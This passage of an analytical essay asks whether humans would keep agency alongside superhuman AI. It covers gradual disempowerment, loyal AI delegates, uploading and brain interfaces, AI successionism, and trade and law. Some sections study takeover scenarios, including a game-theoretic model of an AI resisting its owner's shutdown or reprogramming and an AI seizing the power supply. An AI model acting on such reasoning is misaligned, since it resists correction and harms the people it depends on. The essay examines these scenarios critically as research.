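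Sahoo's simulation reaches the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as formal ways to contest an AI's decisions. No country has ever been governed like this, so the model can't be checked against history, and these numbers follow only from its assumptions. The simulation is more useful for its mechanism, in which a right to challenge an AI's decision is worth little if nobody still understands the subject well enough to use it.

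### Whether loyal machines could represent people

If human-directed wealth grows slowly because humans are slow, people could let machines manage it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list AI delegates as a possible remedy. A delegate would pursue its owner's interests as quickly and cleverly as any rival machine, so its owner would not have to keep up.

The owner's living costs need not slow the delegate for long, because they become a tiny fraction of a fortune that grows by nearly 30% a year. If everyone had a loyal and fully competitive delegate, the gap in the illustrative example would almost close. The competitive pressure that Bostrom describes against valued traits would also weaken, since delegates could do the work while their owners enjoyed themselves.

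But the reply assumes that developers can make machines loyal, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. Loyal machines would also help people in proportion to what they own. Someone who had lost their job and had no savings would have a machine delegate with nothing to invest or bargain with, unless the state provided some capital early on.

Loyal delegates could also make a bad situation worse by competing with one another. Suppose two countries each had a perfectly loyal AI system as a military adviser. Each adviser might correctly tell its government that removing human approval from its weapons would make the country safer, as long as the other country was likely to do the same. Both governments would get honest advice and end up with an outcome neither wanted. To avoid this, the delegates would have to negotiate binding agreements for their owners as well as compete for them. They might negotiate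 better than human diplomats, but loyalty alone does not guarantee that.

An owner who understood the choices and could dismiss the delegate would still be in charge. But an owner who approved a thousand plans a day without following any of them would have influence only to the extent that the delegate understood what they wanted.

### Whether people would act in time

A slow loss of control would give people time to notice and object, which a sudden takeover would not. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for leaving this out. He says they describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, and that the society they imagine slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Real societies produce movements, counter-movements and conflict, and people react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Customers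 who expect a bank to fail can panic and make it fail, and Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could change politics just as sharply before the technology arrives.

He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. There is some historical support for this. Industrial countries restricted child labour even though it was cheap and their competitors could have kept using it.

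Jedlička is right that the feedback could run in both directions, but his criticism is not entirely fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. They answer "not necessarily". Companies have a reason to get around any limit on AI that sacrifices a lot of money. If only some countries adopt strict limits, the countries whose people have the least influence could end up with the most powerful economies. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect most limits only to delay the problem. The commentator thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with their argument and writes that "all known options seem horrible".

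The child labour laws also passed when factories needed adult workers, who could strike and, increasingly, vote. Opposition to AI would have similar force early on but less later. Jedlička expects major social conflict, which could lead to sensible limits but could also push frightened governments to automate faster.

The time people have depends heavily on the difference in growth rates, which might not stay as large as in the example. Machines need land, power stations and chips, and shortages of these could slow the growth of machine-directed wealth. If it grew by 10% a year instead of 30%, it would take almost 99 years to catch up with human-directed wealth. If the two rates became equal after ten years, people would go on directing 92% of wealth indefinitely, but only 14% if that took thirty years.

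A tax could also hold the shares steady. At the original growth rates, once machines directed a fifth of all wealth, the government would have to return about 15% of machine-directed wealth to human control each year to keep that fraction from rising. This assumes that the tax did not change the growth rates and that owners could not move their machines abroad. The tax would be heavy, but a government that still answered to its voters could impose it, since people would still direct 80% of the wealth. If the government waited until year 40, it would have to collect the tax from an economy in which machines directed 98% of the wealth.

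## The case that humanity would continue as its own altered descendants

People might turn themselves into superhuman minds. In the arguments about displacement and gradual loss, such minds are instead newcomers that humans would have to live alongside. If people did become those minds, the question of what superhuman minds would leave to humanity would be badly put, because those minds would be humanity in a later form.

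Vinge hoped above all that humans would become their own successors in this way. There might still be injustice, but he expected the new minds' knowledge of their roots to temper it.

### Amplifying people

Vinge saw intelligence amplification as the route to this outcome, and he listed projects that researchers could begin at once. Chess tournaments could admit teams of people and computers. Programs that advise people could also take guidance from them. Software could make a group of people more effective than its members, and engineers could eventually connect brains directly to computers. Vinge had hoped that these ideas would give "some clearly safer approaches to the Singularity", but he ended up sure only that they deserved consideration and might give people more options.

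Vinge doubted that amplifying human intelligence would be safe, partly because one of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". He also worried that amplified minds would keep the tendency to see competition as deadly, which humans evolved over millions of years. He thought a mind built from scratch might be much more benign than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon".

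Human instincts are a reason to prefer a mind built from scratch only if its builders can choose its motives, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. People at least know the worst human motives well, and have courts and elections to restrain them. The worry about an elite is harder to answer, because courts and elections work only when nobody is vastly more capable than everyone else. If a few people became superhuman first, the rest could end up as powerless as they would be under machines.

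Chess players have since tried one of Vinge's proposals, teaming humans with computers. Garry Kasparov played a match with computer assistance in 1998, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament that was open to grandmasters with computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner's judgement adds little or nothing. If this is typical, amplification by outside tools gives people a share in superhuman performance only for a while, unless their own minds improve too.

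### Merging with machines

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects human minds to improve by merging with machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels would link neurons to computers, and that the machine part of human thinking would grow until it far exceeded the biological part. He dated the Singularity to 2045. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept that date and predicted that people would start connecting their brains to remote computers in the 2030s. On this view, humans would never face superhuman machines as a separate group.

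Kurzweil also expects AI to reach human level by 2029, so even on his timetable, human-level machines would arrive before the technology that would let people merge with them.

The human part of such a mind might also contribute little. Suppose a person's brain and its machine extension start with equal capacity, and the extension doubles every year while the brain stays the same. After ten years, the brain supplies about a thousandth of the total capacity. The philosopher David Chalmers similarly wrote in *The Singularity* (2010) that people who wanted to match the speed and capacity of non-biological minds would probably have to give up their biological core entirely. Until then, the person's agency would depend on whether the extension's goals matched their own. The loyal AI delegate poses the same problem, but here the delegate is part of its owner's mind.

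### An economy of uploads

Uploading removes the biological core from the start. Robin Hanson explored the consequences in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, where an "em" is a brain emulation, or upload. He thought ems might come before other human-level AI because engineers could copy a brain's organisation without understanding how it produces thought, much as they can move old software to a new computer without rewriting it. In a talk on the subject, he said AI researchers typically told him their field had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level AI, with no noticeable acceleration. He calculated that the rest would take two to four centuries at that rate.

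Most of his predictions follow from the fact that software is cheap to copy. If an em earns more than it costs to run, somebody can make a profit by running another copy and offering it for slightly less. This continues until the profit is gone. In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson gave the wage that remains as the sum of three things, which can be written as

*w* = *h* + *T*/*N* + *p*,

where *h* is the cost of the hardware, *T* is the cost of training an em for the job, *N* is the number of trained copies who share that cost, and *p* is whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work.

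Suppose hardware costs $1 an hour, training costs $1 million, and each em works 10,000 hours. Training adds $100 an hour to the cost of a single em, but only 10 cents if it is spread over 1,000 copies, so the wage falls to $1.10 plus *p*. Once one em has a skill, that skill is no longer scarce and no longer earns high pay. Hanson agreed that minimum wage laws could force pay up, but employers could then move the work to places without them.

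In the society Hanson describes, most ems live in virtual reality and spend most of their time working. Employers often copy whole teams at once, and most ems are copies made for a short task and then deleted. According to Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson suggests that people would regard deleting a copy made a few hours earlier as a rather small loss, though the reviewer was not convinced. Ems with enough savings could retire cheaply by running very slowly.

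This may not count as humanity keeping control. The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib (2016) that Hanson predicts ems' behavior from that of people in general, while also saying that only a tiny, hand-picked group will be copied. Caplan asked why employers would not choose the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics content to serve. If he is right, the ems would be human in origin but would have little wish to control anything.

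In another post on Econlib, Caplan reported that he and Hanson had come to agree almost completely about the future, but described it in opposite ways. Hanson, who counted robots as people, said that most creatures recognisably descended from humans will live near subsistence, while the few who are not robots may do well. Caplan, who did not, restated this as a prediction that humans will stay comfortable while far more numerous machines earn only their subsistence.

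### Machines as heirs

Some writers think humanity could continue even if no individual person survived the change. The roboticist Hans Moravec described uploading in *Mind Children* (1988), but he also regarded intelligent machines as humanity's offspring whether or not they contained anyone's memories. He expected them to work for humans for a time and then seek their own fortunes, while humans, their ageing parents, would "silently fade away". Human culture would continue in minds that no longer needed human bodies.

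The best-known defender of this view today is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, a way of training machines by reward. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable. He reasoned that no authority can decide against it on behalf of all humanity, and that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level. He also argued that, over time, the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power.

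The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton also thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that he cautions against giving them an inferior status. In a keynote covered by BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he told people to approach AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He prefers what he calls decentralised cooperation, in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. At a Shanghai conference in September 2025, he said that organisations and people who benefit from fear of AI were stoking it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

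Patel replied that kinship is not enough. People who expected the next generation to be Nazis would be very worried about handing it power, even though it would be human. This seems right, and also applies to uploads and merged minds. Sutton's argument for inevitability does not answer it, because an outcome can be unavoidable and still be bad. His moral argument is stronger, but it only counts against mistreating machines that can be wronged, and does not require anyone to build them or give them power over everybody else.

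The podcaster Daniel Faggella sets a higher standard for what he calls a worthy successor, an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. He interviewed Sutton for his series on the idea. Faggella's *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* takes its title from a claim that would make the loss of control seem smaller. Bostrom's society without consciousness would fail Faggella's test however intelligent it was. A real candidate would be much harder to judge, since people do not agree on how to tell whether a machine is conscious.

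Jan Kulveit, who helped develop the gradual disempowerment argument, suggested in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that such views spread partly because people who find AI both dangerous and exciting can ease that tension by seeing replacement as noble or inevitable. This may explain why the views are popular, but it doesn't show that they are false, since people can believe true things because they are comforting.

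Even if Sutton and Moravec are right, humans would not stay in control. Parents influence who their children become, but they stop making decisions when they die. The idea of machine heirs is better understood as an argument that humanity could accept losing its agency.

### Whether the later mind would be the same person

Merger and uploading promise more than succession, because the person is supposed to survive. Chalmers considered two arguments about uploading that lead to opposite conclusions. In one, a machine scans a man called Dave without harming him and runs a digital copy. The original Dave is still there, so the copy seems to be someone else. If so, it is hard to see why destroying the original during the scan would make the copy Dave.

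In the second argument, engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job, until nothing biological is left after 100 months. Dave seems to survive the first month, and no later month looks different enough to be the one that kills him. Chalmers assumed that the replacement would preserve consciousness, which he thought likely but could not prove. He was fairly confident that gradual uploading would be a form of survival, and less sure about sudden uploading.

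The philosopher Derek Parfit thought people worry too much about personal identity. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined surgeons placing each half of a man's brain in a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. They cannot both be him, since they are two people, but the operation hardly seems as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connection, through memories, intentions and character traits. Two uploads could both have this connection to the person they were copied from, whichever of them was "really" that person.

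Vinge worried that an immortal mind would either become a repeating loop or outgrow the person it began as. Connection to an earlier self comes in degrees, so a mind could outgrow that person gradually. Parfit distinguished direct connections, such as remembering an experience, from continuity, which needs only an overlapping chain of them. If a mind lost 1% of its remaining direct connections to its original self each year, it would keep about 37% after a century and less than 1% after 500 years. Each year's mind would still be closely connected to the previous year's, so the original person would not die at any particular moment.

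Vinge thought the later mind might be "everything the original was, but so much vastly more". The original might then be only a small part of it. If the mind doubled in size every 50 years, its original contents would make up about a millionth of it after a thousand years.

Agency depends on whether the later mind still acts on what the earlier one cared about. A small part of a mind can have a large influence, as when an adult keeps a promise made decades ago. A growing mind could protect a few commitments, such as letting unaltered humans govern themselves, while everything else about it changed. It would have to choose them well, because protecting too many would bring back the problem of the repeating loop. It might also come to interpret those commitments in ways that would have horrified its original self.

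Copying and merging minds would make this even harder. Vinge wondered whether ethics might one day distinguish oneself from others by how much information flows between them. Two minds that shared nearly everything would then count as one agent, and a copy that had lost contact with its original would become someone else. This would help identify who made a decision, but it gives no reason to expect that the original human would want that decision.

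### What would remain for those who declined

Vinge hoped only that unaltered people would be treated benignly, and Moravec expected them to keep at least the Earth. Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes humans living "comfortably on the margins of the em society", mainly on the returns from their investments, since they could not compete with ems for work.

This would help people who owned property, but not necessarily those who relied on wages. According to Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, technological progress might keep human wages up for some time, but it is highly plausible that they will eventually fall below what people need to live, once land and energy are the main constraints on growth. People without property would then need support from others. They might also upload themselves just to survive, which would hardly be a free choice.

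Sharing a government would be difficult even if everyone meant well. Hanson expects the typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a human. If a parliament took a year to pass a law, such an em would experience a thousand-year wait, so ems would have strong reasons to make their own rules. Voting would also be a problem. If every copy had a vote, ems could outvote humans by copying themselves, but if copies had no vote, most of humanity's descendants would have no say. Humans who declined to change could perhaps keep self-government under separate institutions, but they would probably lose control over humanity's direction to their altered relatives.

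### Where emulation and brain interfaces stand

An upload needs a map of the brain's wiring, knowledge of how its cells behave, and a computer that can run the simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress on all three. The table combines the report's figures with neuron counts from Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*.

| Brain | Neurons | Wiring mapped in full detail | Neurons recorded at once |
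|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | whole nervous system | about half |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brain | tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | about 0.2% | about 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | about 0.00007% | tiny local samples |

The mapped human sample is about a cubic millimetre and contains some 16,000 neurons, of which researchers have fully checked only 104. Mapping also destroys the brain, so any early upload would be sudden, which worried Chalmers more than gradual uploading.

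Flies have attracted the most attention. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video titled "the first multi-behaviour brain upload", in which a virtual fly walked, groomed itself and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model came from research published in 2024, and that Eon planned to emulate a mouse within two years. In September, Januszewski and Jain's *See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which together have over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Enthusiasts soon used the map to play video games.

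The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault answered that "we have not uploaded flies". In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), he explained that a wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons but leaves out their exact strength and delay and the electrical properties of each cell. The 2024 model gave every neuron the same settings and scaled all the connections by a single number. It was still a scientific advance. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, when the model's builders activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reached the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and tests on living flies confirmed some of the model's predictions and contradicted others.

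In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. The simulation ran on 14,000 GPUs and took 120 times as long as a real brain. The team had to guess the wiring from a coarse MRI scan. The simulation was a test of whether computers could handle that scale, not an upload of anyone's mind.

Learning is the largest gap. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong written with help from an AI model, points out that most existing brain models keep their connections fixed. A person emulated this way might behave normally for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories, which is an extreme version of Vinge's repeating loop. If engineers added learning but got its rules slightly wrong, the upload's personality might slowly change, as someone's might after years on a drug.

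Who was uploaded first would depend on cost. Schons, writing for Asimov Press, put the cost of the first human wiring map at about $100 billion and later ones at tens of billions each. The LessWrong post estimates that one real-time emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to rent at $2 per chip. At those prices, hiring a human would be far cheaper, which is the reverse of Hanson's argument about wages. An hourly price of $40,000 would have to halve 13 times to fall below $5. A small group of very expensive uploads would be close to the sinister elite that Vinge's reviewer feared.

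Brain interfaces are further along as medical devices. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, had implanted its device in 21 people by January 2026. According to company figures collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), several participants conveyed 8 to 10 bits a second, the same range as an able-bodied person using a computer mouse. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that in November, Neuralink announced it had worked with more than 30 participants and had permission from US regulators for a larger trial.

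Musk thinks humans and machines may eventually become one, which is the theme of Vance's *The Merge*. But the trials listed on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page are for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or vision loss. Regaining the ability to use a mouse matters enormously to someone who has lost it, but it does not give them superhuman intelligence. In 1993 Vinge thought a connection through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, roughly 100,000 times the rate Neuralink's participants achieve.

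If superhuman AI comes soon, it will therefore probably come before uploading or a deep merger. Schons expects an accurate emulation of an insect-sized brain in three to eight years and of a human brain in decades. The LessWrong author expects AI with general human abilities within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so the centuries that Hanson's argument allowed for now look very unlikely. Large amounts of money could speed up emulation, but fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it.

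Superhuman AI could then help to finish the work. The LessWrong post estimates that the first human emulation would still take about a year or more, because scanning and testing require physical labour. During that time, the machines or their owners could decide whether to upload anyone, whom to upload and what hardware to run them on. Humans could still become their own successors, but only if these already more powerful minds allowed it.

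## The case that humans would keep a place through separate niches, trade and law

People who neither become superhuman nor stop others from doing so will have to live beside stronger minds. They could still keep a place if those minds wanted different things than people do, gained by trading with people, or needed a system of law that also protected people.

### Separate niches

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, the physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that more intelligence does not automatically bring more control. Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. Nielsen defined a dominant AI as one that seizes control of every area where people think their own dominance matters, and he found it highly questionable that one would emerge within a few decades. The alternative was a limited AI, which might be far more intelligent than people but dominate only some area that they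 do not seriously occupy.

Nielsen compared this with the relationship between humans and bacteria. Either could be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means, and humans have never displaced bacteria. Superintelligent machines might likewise have little reason to compete with people for resources, and parts of human life would go on much as before. People might even use such machines, as they have used the *Penicillium* fungus, though Nielsen added that the fungus could also be said to have used people.

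Vinge liked the comparison and agreed that nobody dominates bacteria. He thought people might live among superhuman minds without recognising them as minds, taking them for a force of nature. He also suggested that superintelligences might want to live in different places from humans, such as the surface of a neutron star, the extremely dense remnant of a collapsed star, because it would allow higher data rates. But he cautioned that even if the best minds left, "second and third rate superhumans" might remain stuck on Earth, and they would still be far stronger than people.

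Bacteria also have advantages that humans lack. They are tiny, multiply quickly and live in places that people cannot reach, and people would die without some of them. Humans need farmland, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures, so other large mammals are a closer comparison. Wild mammals now make up about 4% of the total weight of mammals, and people and their livestock make up the rest. Cattle are numerous because people profit from them, but they have no control over their lives.

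Even bacteria can lose most of their territory. Vinge mentioned anaerobic bacteria, which cannot live in oxygen. They lost the Earth's open surface almost two billion years ago, when free oxygen made the atmosphere poisonous to them, and now survive in out-of-the-way places. Similarly, a machine economy could drive people out of most of their territory without attacking them, by heating the planet or covering its farmland.

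Vinge modelled a world of superhuman minds on bacteria and companies. In that world, a very large mind could form to solve a hard problem, then break up into smaller ones, perhaps of human size, for work that required mobility or where communications were poor. Minds of human size might therefore always be useful. But the larger minds could make such minds themselves, so this would not by itself secure a place for existing humans.

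In *Robot* (1999), Hans Moravec proposed a more definite arrangement. Unaltered humans would keep the Earth, competition would be harsh everywhere else, and anyone who wanted to enhance themselves beyond a certain point would have to leave. Vinge classed this as a soft takeoff. It probably has to be one, because machines will start out on Earth, where all the power stations and chip factories are, and people would need time to establish the boundary before the machines could ignore it. An expanding civilisation might lose very little by leaving the Earth alone, but somebody would still have to keep out those who wanted it.

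A niche therefore lets people survive and, in practice, run their own affairs as long as nobody stronger wants the same territory. It gives them no way to defend that territory and no say in what happens outside it.

### Gains from trade

Even machines that wanted the Earth's resources might gain by paying people to work. The reason is comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo described in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because time it spends on one job is time it can't spend on another.

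| | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Most doses of medicine per day | 100 | 1 |
| Most repairs per day | 20 | 2 |
| Doses given up for each repair | 5 | 0.5 |
| Result without trade | 90 doses, 2 repairs | 1 dose |
| Result with trade | 96 doses, 2 repairs | 4 doses |

Suppose the machine needs two repairs a day to keep running. If it does them itself, it loses a tenth of the day and makes 90 doses. If the human does them for two doses each, the machine makes 100 doses and keeps 96, and the human gets four for a day's work that would otherwise have produced one. Any price between half a dose and five doses per repair would leave both sides better off.

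*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026), illustrates the same point with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and can do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is twice as fast, but she should hire the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

The lawyer's time is limited, but an AI can copy itself, so Salib and Goldstein expect its limit to be chips or energy. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If chips are scarce, it may pay people to look after its servers, since it couldn't use the same computing power to control a repair robot and find primes. If energy is scarce, people lose their advantage, because they also need energy and do less with it. The AI would then do better to take the whole power supply and let them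 starve. A more capable AI might avoid this conflict by building fusion reactors, which would make chips the scarce resource again.

A person can also gain from trade without earning enough to live on. Nobody will pay a person more for a job than it would cost to have a machine do it. In the example, the two repairs a person makes in a day would take a machine a tenth of a day, so the person's daily pay cannot exceed a tenth of a machine's daily rent. If a machine rents for $1,000 a day, the limit is $100, which buys ten doses.

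Now suppose machines become a hundred times cheaper. The most a person can earn falls to $1 a day, but medicine is also a hundred times cheaper, so a day's pay still buys ten doses. But if the land that grows a person's food still rents for $5 a day, that person can no longer afford to eat, even though both sides still gain from every trade. The rent might even go up, because the owner could use the land for solar panels or a data centre instead.

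Something like this happened to working horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. They could pull as well as ever, but tractors and trucks did the same work more cheaply, and farmers found better uses for the land that had grown their feed.

Unlike horses, people can own land. If a field is worth more under solar panels than under crops, its owner can rent it out and buy food with the rent. Once machines are cheap enough, people's survival may therefore depend mainly on what they own and whether others respect their ownership.

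### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) worked out where this kind of trade would lead in the long run. His first main assumption is that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of valuable work, including physical and social work, and that the computing each kind requires will settle at a level above zero. His second is that the supply of computing is limited at any given time but grows without bound. He also assumed competitive markets, in which workers and owners of computers are paid what they add to output.

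Restrepo divides work into two types. Bottleneck work is work that the economy must have more and more of in order to keep growing, such as producing energy or advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level without holding up growth. His examples include hospitality, design and the arts, and he suspects that academic economics belongs there too. Under his assumptions:

- Computers eventually do all types of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people.
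- People may keep some supplementary work to themselves.
- Output grows at the same rate as the supply of computing.
- Wages stay positive but cannot exceed the value of the computing needed to replace the worker.
- The share of national income that goes to workers falls towards zero.

Comparative advantage does not leave any of the bottleneck work entirely to people. In the earlier example, a thousand machines would need 2,000 repairs a day, but ten people could do only 20, so the machines would have to do the rest. The price of a repair would rise to five doses, which is what a machine gives up to do one, and each person would earn ten doses a day.

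This is more than the four doses they earned before, but it is also the most they could earn, however many machines there are. The ten people would receive 100 of the 90,100 doses the economy produced each day, or about 0.1%. With a million machines, their 100 doses would be only about 0.0001% of the total.

The shares in the real economy could become far smaller. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 calculations a second, and that all the world's computers might eventually do 10^54. Even at the higher estimate for the brain, eight billion brains would supply about one part in 10^26 of the total. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, summarise the result as economic growth separating from human labour.

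Workers as a group would not become poorer in this model. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they had produced before, so competitive employers would have to pay them at least as much in total. But some workers could lose a great deal during the transition. Wages for a particular skill would drop suddenly, when computers learned the last task that required it, if advances in software set the pace of automation, and would change gradually if the supply of computing did.

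The argument about total wages also assumes that only computing and human skill are scarce. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if other resources the economy needs, such as land and energy, are scarce too, because people in the AI-free zone would have to outbid everyone else for them. He thinks AI would help expand the supply of both. Even if it did not, he expects that wages and income from land together would still rise, though landowners might receive all of the gain.

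Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo expects most human work to escape automation because it is not important enough to replace. His paper is more cautious, raising only the possibility that much of today's work "may never be automated". Its reason is that so many people would be available for such work that their wages would be low, and replacing them would waste computing power. People in those jobs would have little bargaining power.

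Benzell and Fradkin suggest that their paper, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, can be read as a formal version of the argument that a superintelligence might trade with people even if they were like ants to it. The AI researcher Katja Grace points out that the main reason people do not trade with ants is that they cannot talk to them. Ants could do useful jobs, such as cleaning small spaces, if anyone could explain to them what was needed. People can follow instructions and keep agreements, so they would make much better trading partners than ants. These abilities make trade possible, but they do not raise the limit on what a person's work is worth.

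Trade can therefore keep people alive if their wages or property cover food and housing. It also gives them some control over their own lives, since they can turn down offers they dislike. But it doesn't let them steer a civilisation in which their share of the wealth keeps shrinking. Workers could not gain influence by striking either, because, as the title of Restrepo's paper implies, their work would not be missed.

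### Shared law

All this assumes that the stronger side prefers buying to taking. In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson argued that people should therefore worry less about whether machines share their values and more about whether machines obey the same laws. He compared the distant future to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have little work to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property.

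If Hanson is right, people may not need to give machines exactly the right goals. Even Bostrom's bench-making machine might leave people's property alone if breaking the law would leave it with fewer benches.

Salib and Goldstein want to extend private law to AI systems themselves. At present an AI is its owner's property. An owner who finds it has the wrong goals has strong reason to switch it off or reprogram it, and the AI has equally strong reason to resist. They represent this conflict with invented payoffs. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more points by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, even though both would be better off at peace.

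A peace treaty would not solve the problem, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then sell people a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and courts could enforce a deal that small. If each exchange gives both sides three points, 1,667 exchanges give each side 5,001, slightly more than a successful surprise attack would.

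This calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. But if each exchange counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 points, which is still less than the gain from attacking. Peace is worth more only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange. An AI that traded constantly might easily meet this condition, but one that expected only a few deals before somebody switched it off would not.

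Even with a low enough discount on future gains, each side would do best to attack if it expected the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights would help here too, by signaling that people intended to cooperate and by giving AIs something to lose, so that courts could punish them with fines. Salib and Goldstein would withhold some rights, including the right of AIs to copy or improve themselves freely, because an AI that used those rights could quickly become too strong to have any reason to cooperate.

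Some evidence suggests that trade makes peace more likely. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But both cases involve trade between people, who can all hurt each other. The European powers also traded heavily with one another before they went to war in 1914.

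### Who would enforce it

How much the law protects the weaker side depends on how much harm that side could do. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources and that each side is equally likely to win. Each side could expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both should prefer any settlement that gave them more. By the same arithmetic, an AI with a 99% chance of winning could expect about 79%, and people could keep at most about 21% by agreement. If the AI could also win while destroying only 1% of resources, people could keep no more than about 2%. Gains from trade would improve these terms only while people still had something to sell.

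Salib and Goldstein accept that for a sufficiently powerful AI, neither the harm it would suffer in a war nor the gains from trade would be a reason to cooperate. Their proposal also relies on human judges and police officers to enforce it. If people could no longer enforce the law, it would protect them only if the AIs had their own reasons to uphold it.

Hanson answers that machines would need law among themselves, because they would own things, make long-term agreements and want protection from stronger machines. If the same law also covered people, robbing people would set a precedent that could endanger every machine except the strongest.

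Salib and Goldstein mention a historical case that both supports this answer and shows its limits. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the property of merchants whose families had converted from Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business in Portugal, partly because they couldn't recover loans to people the Inquisition then imprisoned. Robbing one group damaged trade for everyone, as Hanson's argument predicts. But the Inquisition did not stop, because it gained from the seizures and other people bore much of the cost.

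Societies can also enforce property rights among their own members while ignoring those of outsiders. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land, but within a few years the federal government forced most of the Cherokee to leave it. American settlers still considered their own farms safe, because everyone could see which group had lost its rights. Machines could tell themselves apart from biological humans just as easily, so they could ignore human property rights without making their own less secure.

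Law would protect people best if the line between humans and machines were hard to draw. In a world with uploads, partly enhanced people and companies that humans and machines owned together, taking property from "humans" would threaten many powerful owners. Having many machines of similar strength would also help, since each would need the others to follow the rules. A singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its rule, would not need law for its own protection.

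People could also lose their property legally. A superhuman negotiator might persuade them to sign terms they didn't understand, and a court that enforced contracts strictly would hold them to those terms. Human law protects children, and adults who cannot understand a contract, by letting them out of many of the agreements they make. A legal system that people shared with much more intelligent minds would have to protect all unaltered humans in a similar way. But that would limit their freedom to run their own affairs, and other minds would have to decide which of their choices were valid.

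Where the rules held, people who owned enough could survive and run their own affairs under legal protection. But property would not give them a say in society's direction, and without that say they could not stop stronger minds from changing the law. Those minds could, for example, tax human land until its owners had to sell, even if every title deed remained valid.

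## The case for protected humans: benevolent guardians and deliberate human rule

Law protects the weaker side only while someone strong enough to enforce it wants to do so. Some writers conclude that people should choose the enforcer before machines surpass humans. One group would give the task to a benevolent superhuman guardian, while the other would leave it to humans and limit what machines may own and decide.

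### A power with no rivals

The argument for a guardian starts from Bostrom's fear that competition would eliminate leisure, art and even consciousness. He thought only a singleton could reliably prevent this. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), he wrote that a singleton can hold off threats to its rule and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a machine, a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship.

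A singleton, such as a world government, can end the competition by changing which traits are rewarded. Suppose minds that only work increase by 3% a year, and minds that also enjoy themselves increase by 2%. A yearly tax of about 1% of the first group's resources would cancel the difference. If one country imposed this tax, it would fall behind its neighbours, or the taxpayers would leave. A world government would face neither problem because it would have no neighbours.

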